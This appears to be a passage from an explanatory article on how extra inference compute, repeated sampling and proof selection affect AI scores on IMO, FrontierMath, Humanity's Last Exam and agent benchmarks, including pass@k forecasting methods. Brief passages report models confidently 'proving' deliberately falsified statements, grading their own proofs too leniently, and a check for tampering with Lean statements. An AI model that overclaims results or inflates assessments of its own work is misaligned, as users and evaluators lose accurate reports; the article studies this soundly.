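The MathArena team gave the 2025 problems to six publicly available models. Each model wrote 32 proofs of each problem, then chose one by comparing them two at a time in a knockout tournament. Human graders scored the winning proof. The team repeated the procedure four times.

| Model | Average score out of 42 | Cost of one run |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 16.0 | $53.61 |
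| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.3 | $107.99 |
| o3 | 7.0 | $55.83 |
| o4-mini | 6.0 | $25.84 |
| Grok 4 | 5.0 | $131.96 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 2.9 | $14.88 |

GPT-5 cost about $9 per submitted proof, compared with 15 cents for an AIME-style answer, and still fell three points short of a bronze medal. But selecting which proofs to submit had helped a great deal. One grader looked through some of the raw proofs and estimated that the models would have scored below 10% without this step.

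A short calculation shows how a bracket can do this. Let p be the share of right proofs at the start of a round, and q the chance that the judge prefers the right proof when it faces a wrong one. The winner of a match is right if both proofs are right, or if one is and the judge picks it:

share after the round = p² + 2p(1 − p)q.

Five rounds reduce 32 proofs to one, and ten rounds reduce 1,024 proofs to one. The table starts from a model that proves the statement in 5% of attempts.

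| Judge picks the right proof | 1 sample | 32 samples | 1,024 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of the time | 5% | 60% | 99.9% |
| 80% of the time | 5% | 40% | 96% |
| 50% of the time | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 40% of the time | 5% | 1.7% | 0.6% |

A judge that is right four times out of five raises 5% to 40%, which is about the size of GPT-5's improvement if the grader's estimate holds for that model. As the last row shows, a larger bracket makes failure more likely if a wrong proof is more persuasive than the right one. The formula also assumes the same q for every pair, but the proofs that reach the late rounds are the most likely to fool the judge.

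Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* argues that public models already had the potential to achieve the gold-level results. When the best of four attempts was counted, Gemini 2.5 Pro had solved one of the problems and made progress on others. This is consistent with the low scores for single attempts, since a model can often produce an occasional correct proof long before it can do so reliably.

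### Full marks in 2026

A year later, systems from the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu (RedNote) scored 42 out of 42. The companies received the problems after the contestants had finished. Their systems solved them within a set time and without human help, and the companies sent the proofs to the Olympiad's organisers for grading. The Straits Times' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* (2026) also reports that seven of the 666 human contestants got full marks.

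Deedy Das, an investor at Menlo Ventures, then reported the same perfect score for four other systems, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot AI. Jurnalul's *Premieră mondială* (2026) notes that AI agents based on Claude graded these four, so their scores depend on a model's ability to spot a flawed proof. Many news reports treated all six results alike.

Cline, a company that makes a coding agent, reported the lowest price. Its *DeepSeek wins IMO gold on 12 cents* reports 30 points for DeepSeek V4 Flash. Cline ran each model several times, kept the best score on each problem according to a language-model judge, and listed the price of only the single best run. The price therefore leaves out other attempts that could have raised the score. For example, a model that solves each problem half the time would average 21 points, but the best of four attempts per problem would average 39.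 Even 20 attempts would have cost only a few dollars, so the result still shows how cheap Olympiad-level proofs had become, but it does not show that a single 12-cent run without a grader would score 30 points.

### Choosing among proofs

Majority voting does not work for proofs, so a person or a program has to check them. This is difficult because one wrong line in a hundred can invalidate a proof, and a model trained to write convincing mathematics will make that line look like the others.

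Language models have become fairly good at grading proofs. Three models graded their own and each other's proofs for the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, and *Beyond Benchmarks* compares their marks with those from a careful human review.

| Proofs written by | Human review | Gemini 3.1 Pro's marks | Claude Opus 4.6's marks | GPT-5.4's marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 95.2% | 95.2% | 95.8% | 95.8% |
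| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74.4% | 85.7% | 80.4% | 74.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47.0% | 66.1% | 58.9% | 47.0% |

GPT-5.4's grades almost matched those of the human reviewers. The other two models graded too generously, especially on the weakest proofs. Claude Opus 4.6 gave its own proofs 12 points too many, which is over a fifth of the points they should have lost. A system that selects among its own weak proofs needs a strict judge, because wrongly accepted proofs limit what it can gain from more samples. These figures are rough because the contest has only six problems.

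False statements are a harder test. The MathArena team altered 87 claims from recent papers to make them false and asked models to prove them. GPT-5.5 avoided claiming a proof 72% of the time, Gemini 3.1 Pro 16% and Claude Opus 4.6 less than 5%. Drawing a thousand samples does not help with a false statement, and a system that has to submit something will submit the most convincing wrong proof.

#### A system that checks and repairs

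Reading a proof also shows where the error is, which voting does not. Neurohive's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Achieved Gold Medal Performance at IMO 2025* describes a system that uses this information. The model writes a proof under instructions that put rigour first, then reviews and improves its draft. Next, it acts as a verifier, checking the proof and writing a bug report. The system uses the report to correct the proof, then checks it again.

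A much easier example than any Olympiad problem is proving that n² + n is even for every whole number n. The first draft might only work out the cases n = 1 to 4, which give 2, 6, 12 and 20, and treat them as a proof. The error listed in the bug report would be that four cases do not prove the statement for all the others. The revised proof might write n² + n as n(n + 1), which is even because one of two neighbouring numbers is always even. A second check should find no errors.

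A stricter version can require several consecutive checks to find no errors. If the verifier misses a certain error 30% of the time and its checks are independent, the error survives five checks only about 0.2% of the time. Repeated checks by one model tend to share mistakes, so the actual survival rate is higher.

With this system, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved five of the six 2025 problems, while it had scored 13.3 points in MathArena's bracket. The two tests used different graders and budgets, so the difference only roughly indicates how much repair helps. Repair can produce a correct proof even when all 32 proofs in a bracket would contain an error.

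#### Lean as a verifier

Lean is a programming language for writing formal proofs. Its proof checker rejects the invalid ones, so it comes close to a perfect verifier.

Lean checks a proof against the formal statement, which may differ from the one the mathematician had in mind. In Lean's natural numbers, for instance, 2 − 3 equals 0, so a careless translation of a problem involving subtraction can change what needs proving. Writing out a formal proof in full is also difficult. For the ArXivLean benchmark, the MathArena team took 41 results from recent papers, had a model translate them into Lean, and had an expert check the translations. The tested models could run Lean code, search its libraries and store useful intermediate results, and a separate program checked that they had not tampered with the statement. GPT-5.5 proved 17% of the results, or about seven, whereas it had answered 74%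 of a different set of research questions that needed only a final answer. A single Lean proof at this level can take thousands of lines, and specialised systems can cost over $50 per problem, according to the paper.

Three months later, an internal version of GPT-6 Astra solved ten well-known open problems in mathematics and computer science, then wrote a Lean proof for each. OpenAI estimated that the tokens needed to find the solutions cost about $2,000 in total, according to thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. That averages $200 per problem, excluding failed attempts and the cost of writing the papers and Lean proofs. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, said the company had tried other major problems without success. If, for example, it had spent $200 on each of 100 problems and solved ten, each success would have cost $2,000. Brown added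 that OpenAI had not spent much on any of the problems and could push test-time compute much further.

### Repeated runs on FrontierMath

Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) gives the clearest published measurement of how much repeated attempts help on hard mathematics problems. Epoch ran GPT-5 32 times on the 290 private problems in the three lower tiers. It also had results from 16 runs of ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI system that can search the web. The table gives the coverage.

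| Runs | GPT-5 | ChatGPT Agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | 27% |
| 2 | 35% | 34% |
| 4 | 39% | 40% |
| 8 | 43% | 45% |
| 16 | 45% | 49% |
| 32 | 46% | |

The first doubling of the number of runs raised GPT-5's coverage, the share of problems solved in at least one run, by 5.4 points, and the last raised it by 1.5. Each doubling added about one point less than the one before, so Epoch estimated that GPT-5 would level off below 50%. Its coverage grew more slowly than the logarithm of the number of runs, whereas Brown, Juravsky and colleagues had found that coverage for Llama and Gemma models grew almost linearly with that logarithm. ChatGPT Agent seemed to have about 6 points left to gain.

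Epoch then picked ten problems that no run of any model had solved and gave GPT-5 another 100 attempts at each. All 1,000 failed. This makes a large reserve of nearly solved problems unlikely, but it leaves room for rare successes. Epoch gives the example of a problem with ten steps, each of which the model gets right half the time. The whole solution then succeeds once in 1,024 attempts. If all ten problems were like that, the chance of seeing no success in the 132 attempts at each would still be

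(1 − 1/1,024)^1,320 ≈ 28%.

Combining different models helped less than one might expect. Together, all the runs Epoch had collected, which used models from several companies, solved 57% of the problems. GPT-5 solved only one problem that no other system had solved. ChatGPT Agent solved 14 such problems, probably because it could look up obscure results. Epoch guessed that all these systems together would solve less than 70% of the problems even if they were run endlessly.

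A user without a verifier should expect to score about 29% on new problems of this kind. Voting among sampled answers might give a different score, but Epoch did not report one. A user with a reliable verifier could get close to 46%, at 32 times the cost.

The number of attempts mattered more than their length. In an earlier run with a limit of 100,000 tokens, GPT-5 scored 25% and exceeded the limit on 3% of the problems. With ten times the limit, it scored 29% and never reached the limit. The tighter limit can explain at most 3 of those 4 points, and the rest must be variation between runs. Epoch had also meant to use high effort, but a bug set it to medium. Epoch later measured 27% for high and 25% for medium on its standard setup, a gap too small to mean much.

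### Faulty problems and the apparent ceiling

Errors in the test caused part of the plateau. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that most of the flags looked valid. When the answer key is wrong, a model can solve the problem in every run without getting credit, so more compute cannot raise the score. The curve then flattens just as it would if the model had reached its limit.

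The October 2025 estimate had allowed for errors in 10% of the problems. If no model could get credit for a third of the 290 problems, GPT-5's 134 solved problems would be 69% of the remaining 193, instead of 46% of the full set. This is an extreme case because the review also covered Tier 4, and some faulty problems may still have accepted a right answer. The true ceiling probably lay in between.

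Epoch AI released a corrected version in June 2026 that fixed 135 problems and removed 12. All models' scores rose, but their order stayed much the same, according to Digital Applied (2026). GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Fable 5 each scored about 87% on the corrected lower tiers. Epoch's 70% limit applied to 2025 models on the uncorrected problems.

### FrontierMath at the end of 2026

In little over a year, models went from solving almost none of Tier 4, the research-level part of FrontierMath, to solving almost all of it. In autumn 2025, GPT-5 Pro solved six of 48 problems, or 13%, in each of two runs. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that the two runs together solved eight, or 17%. In June 2026, Claude Fable 5 scored about 88% on the corrected version. In September, GPT-6 Astra reached 97.6%, according to ASCII's *OpenAI「GPT-6 Astra」驚異の進化 “未知に挑む力”人間超える*. OpenAI rounds this to 98%.

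A score of 97.6% means missing about one of the 43 problems left in the corrected tier. Later that month, Astra also solved the last problem that no model had solved, according to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (henry, 2026). OpenAI funded the creation of FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the original 48 Tier 4 problems and their solutions. That access would be a serious objection to a score of 50%, but it matters less here because a model that misses only one problem must also have solved nearly all of those that Epoch withheld.

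Corrections to the problems account for some of the rise in Tier 4 scores since 2025, and Epoch also now allows more compute. A model can use up to a million tokens per problem and run Python code, but must give an answer once it passes 660,000 tokens. A million output tokens would cost $50 at Astra's price. A score near 100% at one limit doesn't show how much of the allowance the model needed. Like AIME before it, Tier 4 has become too easy to show the effect of a larger budget on the best models, though a sweep across smaller budgets, such as the one by the UK AI Security Institute, can still show where the score begins to fall.

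In *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős*, Burnham presents Epoch's next test, a set of 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. All were unsolved as of August 2026, so there is no answer key that could be wrong. Each problem has a formal statement in Lean, which an AI system has to prove or disprove within a fixed budget.

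## What tests across a range of budgets show

A score at a single budget doesn't show whether the model needed all of that budget or would have done better with more. In June 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, addressed both questions in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026). The institute tracked how scores on seven benchmarks changed as models used up to 100 million tokens on a single task.

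### How AISI ran the tests

The main experiment covered three Anthropic models (Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6) and three OpenAI models (GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4), released between May 2025 and March 2026. All six attempted five benchmarks. The paper also uses earlier AISI results from two cybersecurity tests, with ten models on one and five on the other.

| Benchmark | Content | Tasks | Token cap per run |
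|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench 2.0 | Work on a computer's command line | 86 | 10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Changes to real software | 100 | 30 million |
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 12 | 10 million |
| HealthBench Hard | Medical conversations | 100 | 10 million |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions from many fields | 100 | 5 million |
| Cyber CTFs | Short security challenges | 71 | 50 million |
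| The Last Ones | One simulated network attack in 32 steps | 1 | 100 million |

The caps apply to everything a model reads and writes, including text it rereads on each call. In the main experiment, the same harness ran every model and replaced older material with a summary once the conversation passed 130,000 tokens. A model could submit an answer, keep working and submit again, up to 999 times. The harness ended a run early if another model judged that three or more submissions in a row gave the same answer.

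Each model ran every task five times independently under each of two conditions. In the no-feedback condition, the harness returned only a message that the answer had been saved. In the feedback condition, it reported whether the answer was correct and ended the run after the first correct answer. On HealthBench, which gives partial credit, the harness reported the number of points earned. The cybersecurity tests had only the feedback condition.

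A run counted as a success if any of its submissions was right, even if the model later replaced it with a wrong answer. Without feedback, this gives the model credit for answers it could not identify as right. McFadyen and colleagues also tried counting only the first or only the last submission, and success rates in the no-feedback condition fell on most benchmarks. They fell most on HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then made it worse. They did not fall on SWE-Bench Pro. When any correct submission counts, a model's success rate can never fall as the budget grows, so these curves cannot show harm from overthinking.

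### Gains beyond the usual budgets

For each benchmark, the researchers estimated the largest budget that published evaluations commonly allow, then measured how much scores rose between that budget and the cap. The table gives averages over the six models, with a measure of spread after the ± sign.

| Benchmark | Usual budget | Cap | Gain in points | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
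| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 | 11.4 | 11.9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 | 8.3 | 15.5 |
| TerminalBench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

The FrontierMath result is the most relevant to competition mathematics, but also the least certain. The test had only twelve problems, so each is worth 8.3 points and the average gain is about one and a half problems. The spread of 11 points is almost as large as the gain. The problems also came from the public part of FrontierMath, so newer models may have seen them in training. The result is good evidence that a million-token limit held back some models on some problems, but it does not give a reliable rate of improvement.

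The gain on Humanity's Last Exam was measured on a hundred questions and took a much larger increase in budget. The budget rose 78-fold, from 64,000 tokens to 5 million, so the gain was about 6 points per tenfold increase. Much of it depended on feedback. Resubmitting answers added 25.2 points when the harness told the model whether each answer was right, and 9.3 points when it did not. Models needed about a dozen submissions to get most of this gain. With feedback, a model can work through its candidate answers until one is accepted. Someone asking an expert question usually cannot provide that feedback, but a programmer with good tests can.

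The gains on the two software benchmarks are small partly because of the starting point. Published TerminalBench evaluations use about 0.9 to 7.3 million tokens, and the table measures from the upper figure. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a summary of the same research, compares 1 million tokens with 10 million and reports a rise of about 25% on the same benchmarks. The results are compatible because most of the improvement came at budgets below the largest in common use.

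### The slope at the cap

To decide whether a curve had levelled off, McFadyen and colleagues measured how much the score rose over the last doubling of the budget:

slope at the cap = (score at the cap − score at half the cap) ÷ log₁₀(2)

Dividing the gain over the last doubling by log₁₀(2), about 0.301, converts it into points per tenfold increase. If a model scores 50% at 5 million tokens and 51.5% at 10 million, its slope at the cap is 1.5 ÷ 0.301, or about 5 points. In the paper, a slope below 1 point counts as a plateau, which means a gain of less than 0.3 points over the last doubling.

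By this measure, all six models were still improving on TerminalBench at 10 million tokens, and all ten were still improving on the Cyber CTFs at 50 million. On HealthBench, all six had levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens. Without feedback, five of the six models levelled off on Humanity's Last Exam between 64,000 and 5 million tokens. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early and the newer ones mostly kept improving.

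The plateau labels are rough, especially for mathematics, because a few runs can change them. On Humanity's Last Exam, each model made 500 runs per condition, so two successes during the last doubling are enough to raise the slope above 1. On FrontierMath, each model made only 60, so a single success during the last doubling gives a slope of 5.5 points.

A flat curve can also mean that the models stopped before using their full budgets. Without feedback, 34.5% of TerminalBench runs used up all their tokens, compared with 5.8% on FrontierMath, 1.9% on Humanity's Last Exam and none on HealthBench. The harness ended nearly all the other runs because the model kept submitting the same answer. On HealthBench, these models, in this harness, settled on an answer long before the cap, so the flat curve doesn't show that ten million tokens of medical reasoning would be useless.

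### Reach, reliability and efficiency

A newer model can have a higher curve because of greater reach, reliability or efficiency, which McFadyen and colleagues measured separately. Reach is the share of tasks that a model solves in at least two runs, a threshold meant to exclude lucky successes. Reliability is the share of runs on those tasks that succeed. Efficiency is measured by how few output tokens the model needs to solve them.

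Suppose an old model solves one task in two of its five runs, using 800,000 tokens each time, and never solves a second task. A new model solves the first task in four of five runs, using 400,000 tokens each time, and the second task in two runs. The new model has greater reach, and on the first task it is twice as reliable and twice as efficient. Running the old model for longer might make up for the difference in efficiency, but the old model may never solve the second task.

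Reach grew on all six benchmarks in this analysis, which left out The Last Ones because it is a single task. The estimates compare the newest model with the oldest on tasks of average difficulty. The share of tasks within reach rose by 63 percentage points on FrontierMath, 49 on the Cyber CTFs and 25 on TerminalBench, but only 3.5 on SWE-Bench Pro. Reliability rose on every benchmark except HealthBench.

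Efficiency improved less consistently. The newest model needed about a quarter of the oldest model's output tokens on the Cyber CTFs and about four-fifths on SWE-Bench Pro, while FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam showed no clear change. The comparison is slightly unfair to newer models because they solve harder tasks, which may take more tokens. Limiting it to tasks that every model had solved gave much the same results for Humanity's Last Exam and the four benchmarks with savings, but FrontierMath had only four such problems, too few to repeat the analysis. On ARC-AGI-1, by contrast, most of the fall in cost after the o3 preview came from models using far fewer tokens.

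### One long run or ten short ones

The researchers also used the recorded runs to work out how a model would perform if it split its budget equally among ten shorter runs and got credit if any succeeded.

| Benchmark | One run at the cap | Ten runs, each with a tenth of the budget |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% |
| TerminalBench | 65.7% | 72.0% |
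| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7% | 60.6% |
| HealthBench | 50.1% | 78.4% |

On FrontierMath, splitting the token budget into shorter runs helped only when the total was close to 10 million tokens, because shorter runs ended before the model had made enough progress. Splitting lowered the scores of GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6. On Humanity's Last Exam, splitting gave better results at budgets of about 219,000 tokens or more.

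The HealthBench result is doubtful because a language model graded the answers, and its marks differed from the consensus of two stronger graders with a standard deviation of 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1. McFadyen and colleagues argue that errors in both directions cancel on average, but they do not cancel when only the best of ten marks counts. If the errors were independent and all ten answers equally good, the best mark would be about 0.37 too high. The actual bias is probably smaller, since the errors tended to cluster on the same questions. The grading of Humanity's Last Exam was much more accurate, with only one wrong answer accepted out of 2,186 checked.

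### Longer tasks need more tokens

AISI also compared the number of tokens agents need for a task with the time a skilled person would take. For each of 211 software tasks and 78 security tasks, it found the successful run by any model that used the fewest tokens. That token count rose with the human time roughly as a power law. AISI's figures are thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for a one-hour task and billions for a week's work.

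The fitted exponent is between 0.7 and 1.0, which does not match these examples if it describes how tokens grow with human time. Even an exponent of 1 would raise the number of tokens only 60-fold from a one-minute task to a one-hour task. The exponent may instead describe how task length grows with tokens, in which case a task ten times as long would need 10 to 27 times as many tokens. *Think Fast* (2026), which measures how long a task models can do without writing out their reasoning, provides independent support for this reading. It estimates that a tenfold increase in human time corresponds to roughly 15 times as many reasoning tokens.

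A fixed cap therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. The Last Ones would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model AISI tested could finish it with fewer than 30 million tokens. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, an earlier study by AISI with the security company Irregular, found that models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 to 50 million tokens. Success grew roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the budget. AISI cautioned that it had too few runs to estimate the success rates precisely.

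The cap also affects how fast models seem to improve. Suppose last year's best model could finish tasks that take a person one hour, this year's can finish eight-hour tasks, and a token cap cuts off everything longer than two hours. A capped test would show a doubling in a year when the actual increase was eightfold. AISI measured this effect with the 80% time horizon, which is how long a task takes a person when a model has an 80% chance of completing it. For the best recent models on the Cyber CTFs, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the horizon from about 2 hours to 14. Among models released over the previous year, the upward trend in the horizon was about 60% steeper at the larger budget.

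These results combine two effects. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* points out that a task twice as long naturally costs about twice as much, whether a model or a paid human does it. Spending ten times as much on the same task in the hope of a better result is different, and its returns diminish sooner. In a test that mixes short and long tasks, the score can keep rising simply because a larger budget lets the model finish more of the long ones. Such a curve doesn't show that extra compute would help the model solve a short task it has already failed. AIME questions and ARC puzzles are short for people, so a rising curve on them more likely comes from extra compute on the same task.

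### Plateaus in Artificial Analysis data

Two months after AISI's paper, *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) emphasised how soon the gains run out. The study examined whether inference compute could undermine proposed limits on the compute used to train models. It used public results collected by the testing company Artificial Analysis on four benchmarks: AIME 2025, GPQA Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam and a test of reasoning over long documents. It sorted the results into eight bands by number of output tokens and averaged the ten best scores in each band.

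The averages rose with more tokens, then flattened or fell. The same happened when Ruiloba Portilla grouped the models by half-year of release. Newer models scored higher at the same number of tokens and usually peaked at higher token counts, but the rate of gain showed no consistent trend over time.

Each band contains different models, so these lines do not show how a single model's score changes as it uses more tokens. Suppose a strong model scores 80% with 10,000 tokens and 85% with 20,000, and the only model that uses 50,000 is an older one that scores 70%. A line through the best result in each band rises to 85% and then falls to 70%, although neither model did worse by reasoning longer. The middle bands may also contain more results, which would raise the average of their best ten. On AIME, part of the flattening is unavoidable because the best scores are already near 100%. The study's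 evidence that the best models keep getting better is therefore stronger than its evidence about where any one model's curve levels off.

### Whether the two studies conflict

The two studies mostly cover different ranges of compute. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that models needed between 111,300 and 1.6 million output tokens to reach 70% on GPQA Diamond, depending on how much compute was used to train them. These figures must be totals for the test's 198 questions, since a single response cannot be that long, so they come to between about 560 and 8,000 tokens per question. AISI allowed 5 million tokens for each attempt at a single question of Humanity's Last Exam, though its count includes input tokens.

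The methods also differ. The analysis of Artificial Analysis data explicitly excludes repeated sampling with a filter, whereas AISI's models could submit many answers and, in half the runs, were told which were wrong. On TerminalBench and FrontierMath, they could also run code to check their work. Extra tokens are more useful for testing an idea than for extending reasoning that has already reached an answer.

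The two studies also agree on some points. AISI found plateaus on HealthBench and, for most models, on Humanity's Last Exam without feedback. Its security scores rose steadily, but each equal gain required doubling the budget, so returns per token diminished. Both studies found that newer models could usually benefit from larger budgets. They differ mainly in emphasis. Plateaus are common when a model answers a question in one go, but when an agent could test its work, AISI's caps were often too low to reach them.

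In *When Agents Slow Down*, Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026) gave four commercial coding agents up to 100 million tokens on each of fourteen problems with no known best solution, such as speeding up a program or packing shapes tightly. A program scored every solution, so the researchers could see when each improvement came. To compare problems with different scoring scales, they used Elo ratings, the chess system that turns wins and losses into a single number.

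Independent sampling is a simple baseline for comparison. If each of n + m attempts is equally likely to be the best, the best of n beats the best of the other m with probability n ÷ (n + m), or odds of n to m. Odds of 10 to 1 correspond to an Elo difference of 400 points, so keeping the best of ten times as many independent attempts adds exactly 400 points, whatever the problem.

All four agents kept improving up to 100 million tokens. Several gained more than 400 points per tenfold increase in tokens at first, but all had dropped below that rate by the largest budgets, at which point starting over would have been a better use of tokens than continuing. On one packing problem, Liu and colleagues split the 100 million tokens among three sessions and gained 264 points over a single long session, enough to produce the better solution about 82% of the time. Ten sessions did worse than three.

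These agents' progress slowed but did not plateau, partly because Elo measures only which solution is better, so a rating can rise steadily while the underlying score hardly changes. The problems also came with automatic scorers, which made it easy to keep the best result. Even so, a forecast based on a line fitted to an agent's early progress would have been too high later on.

### Extending o3's curve by another factor of 172

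The o3 preview's score on ARC-AGI-1 rose from 75.7% to 87.5% with 172 times the compute. The table gives several predictions for a further 172-fold increase, to show how much a forecast depends on its assumptions.

| Assumption | Predicted score |
|---|---|
| Straight line against the logarithm of cost | 99.3% |
| Logistic curve | 94.0% |
| Each step removes the same fraction of failures | 93.6% |
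| Voting had already levelled off | 87.5% |

The straight line adds the same 11.8 points again. One more step would take it to 111%, so it must fail somewhere.

A logistic curve is S-shaped and stays between 0% and 100%. It assumes that the odds of success, rather than the score, change by a constant factor. A score of 75.7% means odds of about 3.1 to 1, and 87.5% means exactly 7 to 1, so the odds rose by a factor of 2.25. Another such increase gives

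7 × 2.25 ≈ 15.7 to 1, or 94%.

A logistic curve is a more sensible shape than a straight line, but the standard version always rises toward 100%, even if there are puzzles the model can never solve.

The last prediction applies if o3 chose its answers by majority vote and 1,024 samples had already settled the vote on every puzzle. In that case, another 175,000 samples would not change any answers. This is consistent with *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026), which proves that voting accuracy levels off.

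Testing these predictions directly would cost about $784,000 per puzzle at the listed price, but OpenAI could rule some of them out by drawing random subsets of the 1,024 samples it already recorded for each puzzle and applying the same selection rule to them. At 78 samples, halfway between the two budgets on a logarithmic scale, the straight line predicts 81.6% and the logistic curve 82.4%. A score already close to 87.5% would be strong evidence that more samples had stopped changing the outcome of the vote, while a score near 82% would suggest that they were still helping.

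A rate of improvement measured on other models can't replace this check. Toby Ord's *How well does RL scale* notes that 100 times more inference compute typically raises a reasoning model's score from about 20% to 80%, a 16-fold increase in the odds. At that rate, o3's score would have risen from 75.7% to 98.6% in the high-budget run, 11 points above the actual result. The typical rate comes largely from longer reasoning, while o3's extra compute was used to generate more samples.

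### Forecasting from success rates on individual problems

A better forecast uses the results for each problem separately. A tester who has n samples of a problem, c of them correct, can calculate its coverage for any smaller number k:

estimated coverage = 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k samples out of n, and the fraction is the share of those choices that contain no correct sample. With one correct sample out of five, the estimate for two samples is 1 − 6 ÷ 10 = 40%. One set of n samples gives the whole curve up to k = n without extrapolation, but the formula doesn't work for larger k.

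Schaeffer and colleagues showed in simulations that extrapolating beyond the number of samples drawn by putting each problem's measured success rate into the coverage formula gives biased results. Suppose the true rate is 1% and the tester draws ten samples. About 90% of the time, none is correct, so the measured rate and the forecast for 100 samples are both zero. Otherwise, the measured rate is at least 10% and the forecast is almost 100%. The average forecast is about 10%, but the true coverage at 100 samples is 63%.

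*Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by estimating how success rates vary across the whole test. It assumes that these rates follow a beta distribution, a family of curves between 0 and 1 with two adjustable parameters. The method finds the parameters that best fit the number of successes on each problem, then averages the coverage formula over the resulting curve. In the simplest case, success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the share of problems still unsolved after k samples is 1 ÷ (k + 1), or 10% after nine samples.

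The tests covered mathematics problems, programming problems and harmful requests, for which earlier researchers had collected 10,000 attempts each. Each forecast used a small part of the data and was checked against the rest. Across the models and datasets, the method's forecasts came closest to the measured coverage. The usual alternative, a straight line fitted to the logarithms of coverage and sample count, often predicted coverage above 100%.

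Straight lines on logarithmic axes can also miss a small group of hard problems. Suppose the share of problems unsolved after k samples is

0.9 ÷ k + 0.1 ÷ k^0.1.

The first term dominates at small budgets and the second at large ones. The share of problems left unsolved falls from 100% at one sample to 17% at ten. If it kept falling by the same factor with each tenfold increase in samples, it would reach 0.5% at 1,000 samples, but the formula gives 5%.

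Kazdan and colleagues' method assumes that attempts are independent and that each problem's success rate stays fixed, so it does not cover revision, where one attempt affects the next, or most long-running agents. The researchers also could not use the data to test success rates below about one in 10,000.

Forecasts over a short range can be accurate with very little data. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) used the same kind of model to predict the share of programming problems on which all five of five runs would succeed. For 16 language models, forecasts from two runs were off by 2.3 percentage points on average, and forecasts from three runs by 1.5. Forecasts that assumed all problems were equally hard were off by about 34 points. But going from two runs to five is a far smaller step than going from a thousand to 170,000.

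### What a few samples per problem cannot reveal

Testing more problems does not make up for taking too few samples of each. The next example compares two tests on which a model's success rate averages 25%.

| | Test A | Test B |
|---|---|---|
| Success rates | Half the problems 0%, half 50% | 80% of problems 12.5%, the rest 75% |
| Two samples, none correct | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| Two samples, one correct | 25% | 25% |
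| Two samples, both correct | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| Coverage with 10 samples | 50% | 79% |
| Coverage with 100 samples | 50% | almost 100% |

A tester who draws two samples per problem will see the same pattern on both tests, even with a million problems. Drawing a third sample per problem would begin to distinguish the tests.

Singh and Singh (2026) prove a general version of this result in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*. If a tester draws n samples of each problem and keeps only the number correct, there are always different spreads of success rates that produce the same counts but different coverage beyond n samples. They then calculate the range of possible forecasts, using public data with 10,000 samples per problem. The table gives the share of problems unsolved after 1,000 samples.

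| Test and model | Measured | Possible range from 16 samples | Possible range from 64 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, Llama-3-8B | 6.7% | 0.09–16.8% | 6.6–6.8% |
| MATH, Llama-3-70B | 3.1% | 0.003–7.6% | 3.1–3.2% |
| CodeContests, Llama-3-70B | 71.3% | 50.3–77.5% | 71.3% |

With 16 samples, the highest possible failure rate for Llama-3-70B on MATH is more than 2,600 times the lowest, but possible coverage ranges only from 92% to almost 100%. With 64 samples, the range in coverage nearly disappears.

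These ranges assume the tester knows the exact distribution of success counts, as if there were an unlimited number of problems. Singh and Singh also give a cautious 95% interval for a real test of limited size. For Llama-3-8B on 128 MATH problems with 16 samples each, it typically runs from almost zero to 42% unsolved, which leaves a lot of uncertainty. The interval uses only the number of problems with no correct sample, so a better method could narrow it.

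The beta distribution removes this uncertainty by assuming a particular shape, which may be wrong. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Llama-3-70B solved 126 of 127 problems more than 20% of the time and the other only 13 times in 10,000. A beta curve fitted to 64 samples predicted that 0.001% of problems would remain unsolved after 1,000 samples. The best estimate from the full data was about 0.2%, or 200 times higher. That error hardly matters for a mathematics score but could matter when estimating how often a rare, dangerous failure occurs. On the other three sets of results in the study, the fitted curve predicted too many failures.

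### Forecasting majority votes

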